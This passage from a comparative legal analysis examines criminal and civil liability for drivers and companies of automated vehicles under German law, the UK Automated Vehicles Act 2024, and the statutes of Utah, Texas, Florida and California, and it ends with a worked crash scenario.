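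Second, the Bundesrat objected that manufacturers could define intended use themselves, and so decide when a driver lost the Act's protection. The Bundesregierung replied that no manufacturer would describe its system more narrowly than the law required, because that would reduce its sales. This reply is not very reassuring, because a manufacturer can advertise a feature broadly and still put a long list of exclusions in the manual. The government also warned in the same document that advertising for partly automated systems might mislead consumers.

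The Bundesrat's last complaint was that keeping the user as the driver in effect always left that person liable. It wanted manufacturers to bear strict liability in proportion to how much of the driving their systems did. The government answered that section 1a(4), read together with section 1b, does not mean that the driver is always liable and the manufacturer never is, and that existing product liability law was sufficient.

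The government is right about what the Act says. A driver who stays within section 1b has a defence that McGee did not have. The Bundesrat has the better argument about proof, because the driver must disprove fault, while a claimant against the manufacturer must prove a defect in complicated software. Compulsory insurance reduces the harm this burden does to drivers, but it does not protect them from a criminal sentence.

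### An evaluation without any cars

The Act required the government to evaluate the new rules. When the report appeared in April 2021, Germany had approved no cars under them, and as far as the government knew, nobody had applied. Regulation 157 had been in force for less than three months. The government admitted that its report was therefore not an evaluation in the literal sense, and covered technical standards and laboratory research instead. It proposed a scientific evaluation once such cars were on the road. Researchers would need access to the cars' data and a way to identify the cars in accident statistics.

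Whether Germany's 2017 rules make anyone safer, or treat drivers fairly after a crash, remains largely untested. The country's vehicle authority, the KBA, had approved two Level 3 systems by April 2026, but public sources did not show how many cars had them.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a January bill mostly about matters such as digital driving licences and parking checks, changes only the vocabulary of sections 1a and 1b. It replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated" because the old terms no longer matched international usage. The driver's duties stay the same.

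The lower house passed the bill on 26 March with amendments that leave both sections unchanged (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The states' chamber consented on 8 May (Bundesrat, same title, 2026).

### Mercedes-Benz and BMW drop Level 3

By then both manufacturers with an approved system had decided to stop offering it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the two products:

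| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series, including the i7 |
| Top speed with the system on | 95 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Price | About €6,000 extra | About €6,000 extra |
| Decision in early 2026 | No Level 3 in the new S-Class for now | Level 3 removed from the 7 Series |

Mercedes-Benz's system could drive at 95 km/h only in flowing traffic, behind another vehicle, and in the right-hand lane of the motorway, which in Germany is the lane lorries mostly use.

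According to press reports, Mercedes-Benz made its decision because demand did not justify the cost, and turned to an advanced Level 2 system for city traffic and country roads. BMW cited the same reason for its decision. Its system needed more elaborate sensors and more computing power, and drivers could use it only in a narrow range of conditions.

Neither company is reported to have blamed the driver's duties under section 1b, so the withdrawals are poor evidence that those duties put buyers off. Studies and industry bodies mostly point to the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards, which makes it hard to sell such cars profitably outside Germany. Few people may also be willing to pay €6,000 for a system that lets them read emails while the car follows a lorry.

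Copying the German approach requires cars with expensive equipment. Before a driver can safely look away, the car must be able to detect when it is reaching its limits, keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. A Level 2 system can do without some of this equipment because the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for any lapse.

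## The UK's user-in-charge: a driver excused for how the car drives

Under German law, a court has to decide after a crash whether the driver of a Level 3 car was alert enough. The UK Parliament tried to settle more of the question in advance in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car, called the "user-in-charge", will commit no offence because of how the car drives, unless one of four exceptions applies. For every other purpose, they still count as the driver.

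The government had not brought these rules into force by June 2026 and apparently still has not, so nobody can rely on them yet. Once in force, they will cover England, Wales and Scotland.

The scheme comes from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They held more than 350 meetings and, in January 2022, made 75 recommendations, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The main aim was to clarify who is responsible. Drivers who use assistance technology stay responsible at all times, and legal responsibility changes only when a system can drive with no human input. The Bundesrat had complained that German drivers could not tell what the law expected of them, and a clear distinction like this is one way to address that complaint.

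### A car that nobody has to watch

Any case under the Act starts with the car. Section 1 sets a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives two conditions for travelling "autonomously":

- Equipment controls the vehicle's motion, and no individual does.
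- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

The monitoring condition rules out the cars in all four American cases, because each needed a person to watch the road. It would also rule out a car that depends on someone in a control room ready to brake, because the Act does not limit the condition to people inside the vehicle.

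The test is about what the car can do without anyone monitoring it, so a car still counts as self-driving if its user chooses to watch the road. In the test, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

The Vehicle Certification Agency then assesses the vehicle, and the transport secretary decides whether to authorise it. Authorisation is separate from type approval, which checks that a vehicle meets technical standards. Each authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the car passes the test, how its self-driving feature switches on and off, and whether the feature needs a user-in-charge. If it doesn't, a licensed operator outside the vehicle must oversee the journey. A public register lists every authorisation and the company responsible.

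The Bundesrat objected that German manufacturers could define the intended use of their own systems. In Britain, the authorisation will set the limits on use, and before any user looks away, a minister will have decided that nobody needs to watch the car. MJ Rathbun's operator decided alone that nobody needed to watch the agent.

### Becoming a user-in-charge

Suppose that Lena borrows Jonas's car again, this time in Britain and with the Act fully in force. The car has a motorway feature that the transport secretary has authorised. Under section 46, Lena is the user-in-charge if three conditions hold:

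1. The car is an authorised vehicle with an authorised user-in-charge feature.
2. That feature is engaged.
3. She is in the car and in position to control it, but is not controlling it.

None of these conditions requires her to pay attention to the road. Once she takes control, she is an ordinary driver again.

Under the third condition, a British court may have to decide whether someone asleep in a moving car is "in position" to control it. American courts disagree about a similar question, whether a drunk person asleep in a parked car is operating it. The Department for Transport considers that a user-in-charge must be awake, but section 46 does not contain the word "awake". A sleeper has no immunity if a court decides that they are not in position, but if staying awake is only a separate duty, they keep the immunity until the time to respond to a demand to take over runs out.

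The case would be clearer if Lena climbed into the back seat. She would stop being the user-in-charge, but section 49 would still treat her as the driver until somebody else took her place or the feature disengaged. She would also commit a new offence of using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it and no licensed operator overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

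### What the immunity covers

Section 47 of the Act gives a user-in-charge immunity from any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". If the car speeds, drifts out of its lane or fails to signal, Lena has committed no offence. The immunity also covers the most serious driving offences, including causing death by dangerous driving, and minor breaches that lead only to a penalty charge.

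The immunity does not cover the driver's own condition or qualifications. If Lena is over the alcohol limit, a court can convict her of that however well the car drives. But if the car then kills a pedestrian by driving badly, she apparently does not commit the more serious offence of causing death by careless driving while under the influence, because the Act classes that as an offence about the manner of driving.

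The law may still protect Lena just after she takes over. Suppose the car brakes too late for a queue of traffic, and she grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. She is now driving, but the crash results from what the car did while she was the user-in-charge. She commits no offence unless her own driving after she took over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the crash. Without this rule, users would have a reason to keep their hands off the wheel in an emergency, and they could be blamed for a crash because the car handed back control at the last moment.

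Unlike German law, section 47 imposes no duty to take over when the need is obvious but the car has given no warning. If snow starts to fall and the car gives no warning, Lena may go on reading. If she looks up, sees a ladder in the lane and does nothing, she still appears to be immune from prosecution for how the car drives.

This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the self-driving test. A car passes only if it can travel safely with nobody monitoring it, so a duty to notice ladders would bring back monitoring that a passing car doesn't need. It would also reward the user who never looks up. The drawback is that the law relies entirely on the car to spot the ladder. The immunity covers only offences, so a civil court could still consider whether Lena was negligent.

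### When the car asks her to take over

A user-in-charge feature may meet situations that it can't handle. The car then issues a transition demand, as in Germany, and Lena has until the end of the "transition period" to take control. Section 7 obliges the transport secretary to set requirements designed to secure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to people with disabilities
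- the period is long enough to prepare to take control and then take it
- the car keeps driving autonomously, safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives a further signal when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over by then.

Under section 7, a car that relied on sound alone would presumably fail, because a deaf person can hold a driving licence.

The transition period also sets a legal deadline for the user. In Germany, the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 do not set such a deadline, so a driver who takes over after nine seconds may still be at fault for hesitating. In Britain, Lena keeps her immunity until the period ends, so she can finish her sentence and take over in the ninth second of ten without committing a driving offence. This gives her certainty, but the car has to be able to drive safely for the whole period.

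The Act uses the same mechanism for police instructions. If an officer signals the car to stop, the car may immediately issue a transition demand and pass the instruction on to Lena. The instruction binds her once she takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first.

### Where the immunity stops

Section 48 lists the four exceptions:

| Lena loses the immunity if | Example | She keeps it if |
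|---|---|---|
| The transition period has run out | She ignores the demand, and another driver hits her car after it stops in a motorway lane | The offence results from the car failing to deal safely with her not taking over, as its authorisation requires |
| She leaves a badly parked car | The car stops on double yellow lines and she walks away | She did not leave voluntarily |
| A toll or charge goes unpaid | The car enters London's congestion charge zone | No exception |
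| Tampering lets the feature run where it is not authorised | She alters the software so that the car drives itself on country lanes | Someone else tampered with it without her knowledge, or the car engaged there because of a fault |

Even if Lena loses the immunity, the prosecution must still prove an offence, and under section 49 a court may not treat the car's behaviour as her doing when it was not. If she keeps reading through a demand to take over and the car stops in a live lane, prosecutors would have to argue that a careful driver would have taken over, which would not be difficult.

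The example in the first row depends on a detail ministers have not settled. Regulation 157 allows a car to make its safe stop in its own lane. If that counts as dealing "safely" with an unresponsive user under the British requirements, Lena may be held responsible for the danger the stationary car creates. If the car must instead reach the hard shoulder where it can, she keeps her immunity when it fails to do so.

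The exception for tampering is also much narrower than the German rule on intended use. In Britain, Lena loses her immunity outside the authorised places only if she deliberately interfered with the car or knew that someone else had. Otherwise, the car has to detect its own limits.

### Still the driver for everything else

Under section 49, the user-in-charge is "the driver of, and driving, the vehicle" for the purposes of any enactment. The Act therefore removes the user-in-charge's liability for how the car drives but keeps their status as driver. If Parliament had abolished that status, it would have had to rewrite every traffic law that puts a duty on drivers.

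Many of those duties have nothing to do with steering or braking. The list below draws on the Explanatory Notes and on a call for evidence, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Lena must:

- hold the right licence and not be disqualified
- stay within the limits for alcohol and drugs
- stay awake, in the driving seat and able to take over within the transition period
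- keep off her mobile phone
- make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy, that any load is secure and that children wear seat belts
- deal with parking, tolls and charges.

Under the rule on phones, she could read her emails on the car's built-in screen but not on her phone. This makes sense as a safety measure, because the car will switch off its own screen when it issues a transition demand but cannot switch off a phone, and a user absorbed in a phone might miss the demand.

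Section 54 adds section 3C to the Road Traffic Act 1988, creating an offence that fits the user-in-charge more closely. The user commits it if, when the self-driving feature was engaged, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's state made it dangerous to use. If Jonas has tied a wardrobe to the roof with string and Lena engages the motorway feature anyway, she can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the wardrobe falls off and kills the motorcyclist.

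This offence places a duty on the user before she sets off, the one moment when she is certain to be involved. Lena can check the roof then, even though she cannot know how the software will react to a lorry an hour later.

### Proving it in court

To use the immunity at a criminal trial, Lena must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. Defendants normally meet such a burden by showing that something is more likely than not. If she argues that the car failed to deal safely with her not taking over, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

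A user-in-charge who was reading emails is a poor witness to what the car did, so she will depend on its data. The Law Commissions recommended that cars record the date, time and location whenever the self-driving feature starts or stops, or the car issues a transition demand or detects a collision. They wanted the data kept for 39 months, which covers the three years people usually have to bring an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the records. They meant to help insurers settle claims, but the same records could also be evidence for or against a user-in-charge in a criminal case. The government is considering the 39-month rule.

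Section 51 also protects a user who relies on an authorisation that has lapsed. If the transport secretary suspends the car's authorisation overnight and Lena could not reasonably be expected to know, she keeps her immunity.

### The company that answers instead

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to do the job. It must also make sure the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test for as long as the vehicle is authorised.

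If the car does 80 miles per hour in a 70 zone, it commits a "traffic infraction", and nobody commits the offence of speeding. A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if an individual had been in control. When applying this definition, the regulator assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so it never has to ask about intent, just as the court in *Packin* did not need to know whether Packin meant to speed.

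The transport secretary can respond to an infraction in several ways:

- A compliance notice requires the company to take steps against similar infractions, for instance by correcting its software.
- A redress notice requires it to make up for the harm or inconvenience to road users, which can include paying them.
- A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine. Regulations will set the maximum and may link it to the company's turnover.
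- The transport secretary can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

These powers suit software better than a driving ban would, because a fault in an update may affect every car of the same model, and a compliance notice can deal with all of them.

The Act also creates criminal offences for companies, but they concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. If accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone, individuals who share the company's guilt can be imprisoned for up to 14 years. A company may have to nominate a person to be responsible for its information, and that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. The Law Commissions had found that existing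 offences such as corporate manslaughter and fraud left gaps, and the system depends on companies being candid.

This partly answers Elish's objection that the nearest human absorbs the blame. Lena cannot become a moral crumple zone for the car's driving, at least in a criminal court, and a named company has to answer to a regulator. But the Act does not transfer the driver's criminal liability to the company. If badly designed software kills someone and the company has reported honestly throughout, it can face penalties and lose its authorisation, but the Act contains no offence equivalent to causing death by careless driving. Prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter.

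The scheme would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car needed her to monitor it, so it would have failed the self-driving test and she would have had the same liability as any ordinary driver. The immunity does not help people whose job is to supervise a system that isn't yet good enough to drive unsupervised.

### The insurer pays first

The injured motorcyclist cares more about compensation than prosecutions. If Lena did nothing wrong, a negligence claim against her may fail, and a claim against the manufacturer is hard to prove.

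The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of an automated vehicle directly liable for an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and can recover what it paid from whoever was responsible. These provisions took effect on 21 April 2021, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. They do not change the rules on when a driver or manufacturer is liable.

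The motorcyclist therefore claims from the car's insurer, which may then pursue the manufacturer or the driver of another vehicle. Lena can also claim if she is hurt. Ordinary compulsory insurance covers a driver's liability to other people but not the driver's own injuries. While the car drives itself, however, she is in much the same position as a passenger. Her compensation might fall if, for example, she had loaded the car unsafely.

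In Germany, insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail for lack of data. The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly, and the government has accepted the recommendation. The 2024 Act does not include this duty, but ministers can impose it as a condition of authorisation.

The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves safely. The 2024 Act will replace that list with its own authorisation process, so a single decision will determine both whether the user is immune and whether the insurer pays first.

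### Questions ministers have left open

The Act does not set the length of the transition period. In the call for evidence, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the Department for Transport asked whether there should be a fixed minimum and whether it should vary with the situation or the user. The Department described the ten seconds in Regulation 157 as a de facto international benchmark. A draft of the new UN regulation on automated driving systems set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their own figure.

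A fixed number would be easier for users and courts to apply. But the British period also decides when a person becomes open to prosecution, so if the number were too short, people would be punished for delays that the designers should have expected. A minimum that manufacturers must lengthen when their own evidence shows that users need more time would reduce that risk.

The department also asked what users-in-charge should be allowed to do while the car drives. It can lift existing bans, including the one on using phones, through regulations under section 50. It asked whether users-in-charge need special training, how often they should repeat it, and how to tell them when an authorisation changes.

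The safety standard is further along. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved that statement. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), including that cars should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, respond to the emergency services and drive themselves only within their design limits.

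The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more demanding one. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that going beyond the international rules would delay cars that might save lives. It rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to provide the data.

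To support its case, the government cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. Those cars had no human behind the wheel, so the figure does not measure how safely a car hands control back to a person. The draft principles also leave out the handover, which the government intends to cover elsewhere in the rules. The handover carries the greatest legal risk for a user-in-charge and is the least settled part of the scheme.

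### Words that carmakers may not use

The distinction between self-driving and driver assistance protects people only if they know which one their car offers. The Law Commissions recommended making it a crime to market an unauthorised vehicle as self-driving, because drivers who believe their car can drive itself may stop paying attention when it is unsafe to do so.

From 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict the use of eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Businesses may use these terms to market a vehicle to the public only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. They may still describe a single function with phrases such as "autonomous emergency braking", as long as this does not suggest that the whole car is self-driving.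 Breaking the rule can lead to two years in prison.

"Autopilot", the name of the system that Aziz Riad and McGee were using, is not among the eight. A broader offence in section 79 could cover it. That section bans communications likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself, so a prosecutor would have to show that the name, in context, was likely to confuse them. Section 79 was not yet in force in mid-2026.

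### What applies in December 2026

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, and the rules on users-in-charge are not among the early ones:

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurers pay victims first (2018 Act) | In force since 21 April 2021 |
| Offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts extended to software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated taxi and bus services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
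| Reserved marketing terms | From 7 January 2027 |
| Self-driving test, authorisation, company duties and user-in-charge immunity (sections 1 to 52) | Not in force in June 2026; no start date set |

The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. Simmons & Simmons noted that by late July the government had not responded to the evidence on transition periods and permitted activities. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the government's target for the full scheme; ministers had originally planned it for 2026.

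Until then, a driver in Britain who reads emails while an assistance system steers has no more legal protection than McGee had when he reached for his phone.

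## US state laws that name the driving system as operator

While an automated driving system is switched on, the laws of Utah, Texas and Florida make the system the vehicle's operator. Germany instead reduces the driver's duties, and Britain will excuse the driver for how the car drives.

When a law names the software as the operator, the person in the seat is free of that role only for some purposes, which vary between the three states. The software also cannot pay a fine or hold a licence.

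### The wording in Utah, Texas and Florida

Utah enacted its rule, section 41-26-104 of the Utah Code, in 2019. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, extended it. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* rewrote the Texas rule, section 545.454 of the Transportation Code. Florida's rule is section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024).

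| State | Operative words | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | "When an ADS is operating a motor vehicle, the ADS is the operator" | "For the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws" |
| Texas | "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle" | Generally, "including" when assessing compliance with traffic laws |
| Florida | The system "shall be deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle" | The state's traffic chapter, "unless the context otherwise requires" |

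"ADS" is short for automated driving system. In Utah it must also "satisfy electronically" every physical act the law requires of a driver.

The limits in the last column could affect whether the person in the seat can be charged with homicide if someone dies. Florida defines vehicular homicide in a different chapter from its traffic rules, so a prosecutor could argue that the person was still operating the car for that offence. A Utah prosecutor could argue that a homicide charge does not involve assessing compliance with a traffic law. The Texas wording is the broadest, because "including" implies that the system is the operator for other purposes too.

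Florida and Texas both used to name a person as the operator. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), the operator was whoever caused the technology to engage. In Texas, it was the owner of the driving system, "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic law. The old Texas definition of a driving system, preserved in the Texas Statutes' *Definitions* (2023), excluded Level 3 systems because it required a system to drive "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator" and to handle its own failures. The 2025 Texas law removed that wording, so the definition now covers Level 3 systems.

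None of these rules helps the driver of a Level 2 car. McGee crashed in Florida, but he would still be the operator under the current wording of the state's law because Autopilot required him to watch the road.

The Utah Code's *Definitions* (2026) added a condition that a system counts as an ADS only if it conforms to the federal safety standards in effect when the vehicle was made. American manufacturers certify this themselves. If a lawyer later shows that a car did not conform, even a careful user may lose the benefit of section 104 because of something they could not have checked. British law, by contrast, will protect a user who could not have known that a car's authorisation had lapsed.

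### Who gets the ticket

Utah exempts the driving system from needing a driving licence. Texas requires no licensed human for a Level 4 or 5 vehicle while its system is engaged, and Florida's licensing chapter does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle running without a human operator (Florida Statutes, *Exemption*, 2025). A Level 3 car still needs a licensed person. Utah defines this "fallback-ready user" as a human driver with a valid licence who is ready to take over if the system fails or prompts them to.

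Fines are harder to assign when the driving system is the operator. Texas sends the citation to the vehicle's owner or, if a business runs the vehicle under a state authorisation, to that business. Companies need this authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. They must declare, among other things, that each vehicle can obey traffic law, has a recording device and insurance, and can stop itself after a failure. Running such a service without authorisation is a crime, and each day is a separate offence. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can also suspend or revoke an authorisation if an unsafe vehicle has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to.

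But the citation rule covers only an "automated motor vehicle", which Texas law defines as one capable of Level 4 or 5. If Lena's Level 3 car speeds through Houston, the system is the operator and the statute does not name anyone to receive the ticket. An officer might ticket Lena anyway, but she would have a good argument that she was not the operator.

TxDMV's advice to police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), describes the operator as "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". That is close to the rule Florida abandoned, and it contradicts the Texas statute, which a court would follow. The sheet is mainly about commercial fleets, and the department probably wanted to tell officers which company to contact, since calling the software the operator doesn't identify the company.

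Utah's section 104 makes the system "responsible for the compliant operation of the vehicle", but neither that section nor Florida's section 316.85 names anyone to pay a fine. Under the Utah Code's *Operation of motor vehicles equipped with an automated driving system* (2025), the state may instead revoke the car's registration, depriving the owner of its use, if the system drives unsafely or if someone engages it unsafely.

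Since May 2026, Utah has let injury victims claim from a vehicle's registered owner, or from whoever sent the vehicle out, under a rule that covers only Levels 4 and 5. The victim must prove that the driving system was engaged and was a proximate cause of the harm, but need not prove negligence or a defect. The claim is worth at most $100,000, including costs and fees, and a victim who recovers this money cannot bring any other civil claim for the injury.

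Someone with larger losses can instead sue the manufacturer over a defect. They must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the system, used at scale, injures more people than human drivers would. Because of the second condition, a claim by someone run over by a car with an obvious fault would fail if the fleet as a whole was safer than human drivers.

Cabrera (2026) reported in *Utah lawmakers approve legal framework for driverless cars, hoping to attract companies* that the bill's sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, wanted to give companies "some business certainty". Jake Lee of the Utah Association for Justice objected that the bill gave many protections to "largely untested technology", but welcomed a planned review. The new liability rules expire on 1 July 2030 unless the legislature renews them.

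### A company that agrees to be the driver

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers, judges and legislators that drafts model laws for the states, proposed a more direct solution in its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). Under the Act, a company declares that it will be the legal driver. This "automated-driving provider" is then the "exclusive driver" and "exclusive operator" of its vehicles whenever they drive themselves.

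ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021) goes through the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The company declares itself a provider, under penalty of perjury. It must have played a substantial part in developing a driving system, and must either have sent the federal regulator a safety self-assessment or be a registered manufacturer.
2. It designates the particular vehicles it will answer for.
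3. The owner registers the vehicle. The state will not register an automated vehicle that no provider has designated.

The provider gets the speeding tickets. It doesn't need a driving licence, but the state can investigate it, refuse to recognise its declaration or withdraw recognition later. The provider must also appoint a state agency to receive legal papers on its behalf, so a victim doesn't have to track the provider down.

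The Act requires a provider to take reasonable steps to comply with traffic law. A provider does not break the law merely by deploying a car that could cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, but it is responsible for any violation the car does commit.

The provider stays the driver until a human ends the automated operation, even after a breakdown or a takeover demand that the user ignores. This protects a Level 3 user more than British law will, because Lena could let a ten-second warning run out and the provider would still be the only driver. It also gives her less legal reason to respond. The Act does not cover test vehicles, so it would not have helped Vasquez.

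The Uniform Act has no legal force unless a state enacts it, so a person's status can change during a journey between states. If Lena's car crosses from a state that has adopted the Act into one that has not, she could become the driver without touching the wheel because, as ATPRC explains, the second state's ordinary definition of a driver applies.

This method depends on the state's existing registration of cars, which lets it refuse a number plate until a company accepts responsibility. The AI agent MJ Rathbun needed no registration to open an account and start publishing, so no public authority had a similar chance to ask who would be responsible for it.

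### California's notices to manufacturers

According to *Automated Driving Roles*, California defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The state also identifies a responsible company, without calling the company or its software the operator. But police had no good way to deal with a driverless car that made an illegal turn. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department, told the Miami Herald that new rules would "address the gap" in how the state handled moving violations by these cars.

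Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees an apparent violation by an autonomous vehicle has been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows the officer to tell the vehicle's remote operator that a notice is coming. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours of receiving the notice. The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix. The Washington Times (2026) reported that if the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

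Groveman explains in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that California sends citations to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This is a better reason than Texas has for sending a ticket to a private owner. An owner whose Level 4 car misread a speed sign could pay the fine but not correct the software, and every other car of the same model might misread the same sign.

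The notice does not change California's definition of an operator. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat is still the operator, even while they are reading.

### Does the manufacturer's description bind a court?

That definition matters for a warning that William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, August 2023). Mercedes-Benz was about to offer a Level 3 system in California and Nevada that would let customers read or watch a video while the car drove.

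Widen and Koopman point out that the manufacturer's intention determines a car's level but does not necessarily decide who is criminally liable. A company can't change criminal law by what it writes in the owner's manual. Uber described its test car as Level 4, but prosecutors still charged the person in the driver's seat. Unless a statute prevents it, a court could also hold a Level 3 user criminally liable for what happens while the system is driving.

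They want law reform to settle three questions:

- Can the user be criminally liable for what the car does while the system is engaged?
- After a takeover request, does the user become liable at once or only after a grace period? The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 have no legal force in the United States, and a car might ask for help when nobody could avoid the crash in that time.
- If the user is not liable, is the manufacturer?

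They list these as points to clarify but do not draft a statute. They also argue that manufacturers should want clear answers, since it would be hard to sell a car that lets its owner read a book while it drives but leaves them open to prosecution.

Utah, Texas and Florida have answered the first question for traffic offences. Only Utah has a specific rule on the second question for Level 3 systems. Under that rule, the system stays responsible after a request to intervene "until disengagement of the ADS". Utah defines the request as a notification that the user should "promptly" take over, but does not specify a number of seconds. All three states release the user from liability for driving offences, but none has created a matching offence for manufacturers.

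Utah and Texas define Levels 3, 4 and 5 by reference to SAE's standard, which classifies a feature by its design, so the manufacturer's intention is part of the legal test. Customers may stop being operators while a system designed as Level 3 drives, but they remain responsible the whole time if the company calls a very similar system Level 2 and tells them to watch the road. A court could still examine whether the system meets the standard's criteria, but the company has considerable control over whether its customers count as operators.

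### One crash under three statutes

Suppose Lena is reading emails on the built-in screen of Jonas's Level 3 car as it travels at 60 km/h on a motorway. The car signals that she must take over. It gives her ten seconds before it begins a safe stop, and she does nothing.

In one version, the car hits a motorcyclist ahead at full speed after 6 seconds. In the other, it hits the motorcyclist after 12 seconds, having braked at 4 m/s² for the last two seconds and slowed to about 31 km/h.

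The British entries below assume that the Automated Vehicles Act is fully in force and that the car's authorisation sets a ten-second transition period. In Utah, the ten-second period is only a feature of the car.

| | Collision at 6 seconds | Collision at 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, criminal | Lena is liable only if her delay was already culpable and caused the injury | Her delay is much harder to excuse |
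| Germany, civil | Jonas is strictly liable and Lena is presumed to be at fault | The same |
| UK, criminal | Lena is immune for how the car drives | She loses the immunity, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with her not taking over |
| UK, civil | The car's insurer pays the victim directly | The same |
| Utah, traffic offences | The system is the operator | The system is still the operator if it is engaged; if it has switched itself off, Lena probably is |
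| Utah, civil | The motorcyclist must prove that Lena was negligent or the car defective | The same, but Lena's negligence is easier to prove |

In Germany, the question under section 1b is whether Lena was at fault for hesitating. Six seconds is near the bottom of the range recommended in the simulator research, so a criminal court might well accept that an alert person would still have been getting ready to take over. At 12 seconds, she would need a good reason for not noticing the demand. The prosecution must prove her fault in either case, because the presumption against her applies only to compensation.

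British law distinguishes most sharply between the two times. At 6 seconds, Lena keeps her immunity under sections 47 and 48, but at 12 seconds it depends on what caused the crash. If the car braked too gently for a motorcyclist it should have detected, it has probably failed to deal safely with her not taking over, in which case she keeps her immunity. If the car stopped as its authorisation required and the crash happened because nobody steered around the motorcyclist, a court can ask whether a careful driver would have taken over.

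In Utah the result depends on whether the system was still engaged, so the car's design could determine whether Lena is liable. If the car brakes to a standstill before the system switches off, the system is still responsible at 12 seconds. If the system switches off when the ten seconds run out, its responsibility ends then, even if Lena hasn't touched the controls. Level 4 and 5 systems, by contrast, stay responsible until a human begins to drive. Utah also lets a Level 3 system respond to a failure by reaching a safe state or asking for help, so section 103 does not clearly require the car to stop if nobody answers.

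Taking over at the last moment may also be riskier for Lena in Utah. If she grabs the wheel after five and a half seconds and the system disengages, its responsibility under section 104 ends half a second before the crash. Unlike British law, section 104 does not protect a user who takes over just before a crash, although an ordinary carelessness charge would still require proof that she drove badly.

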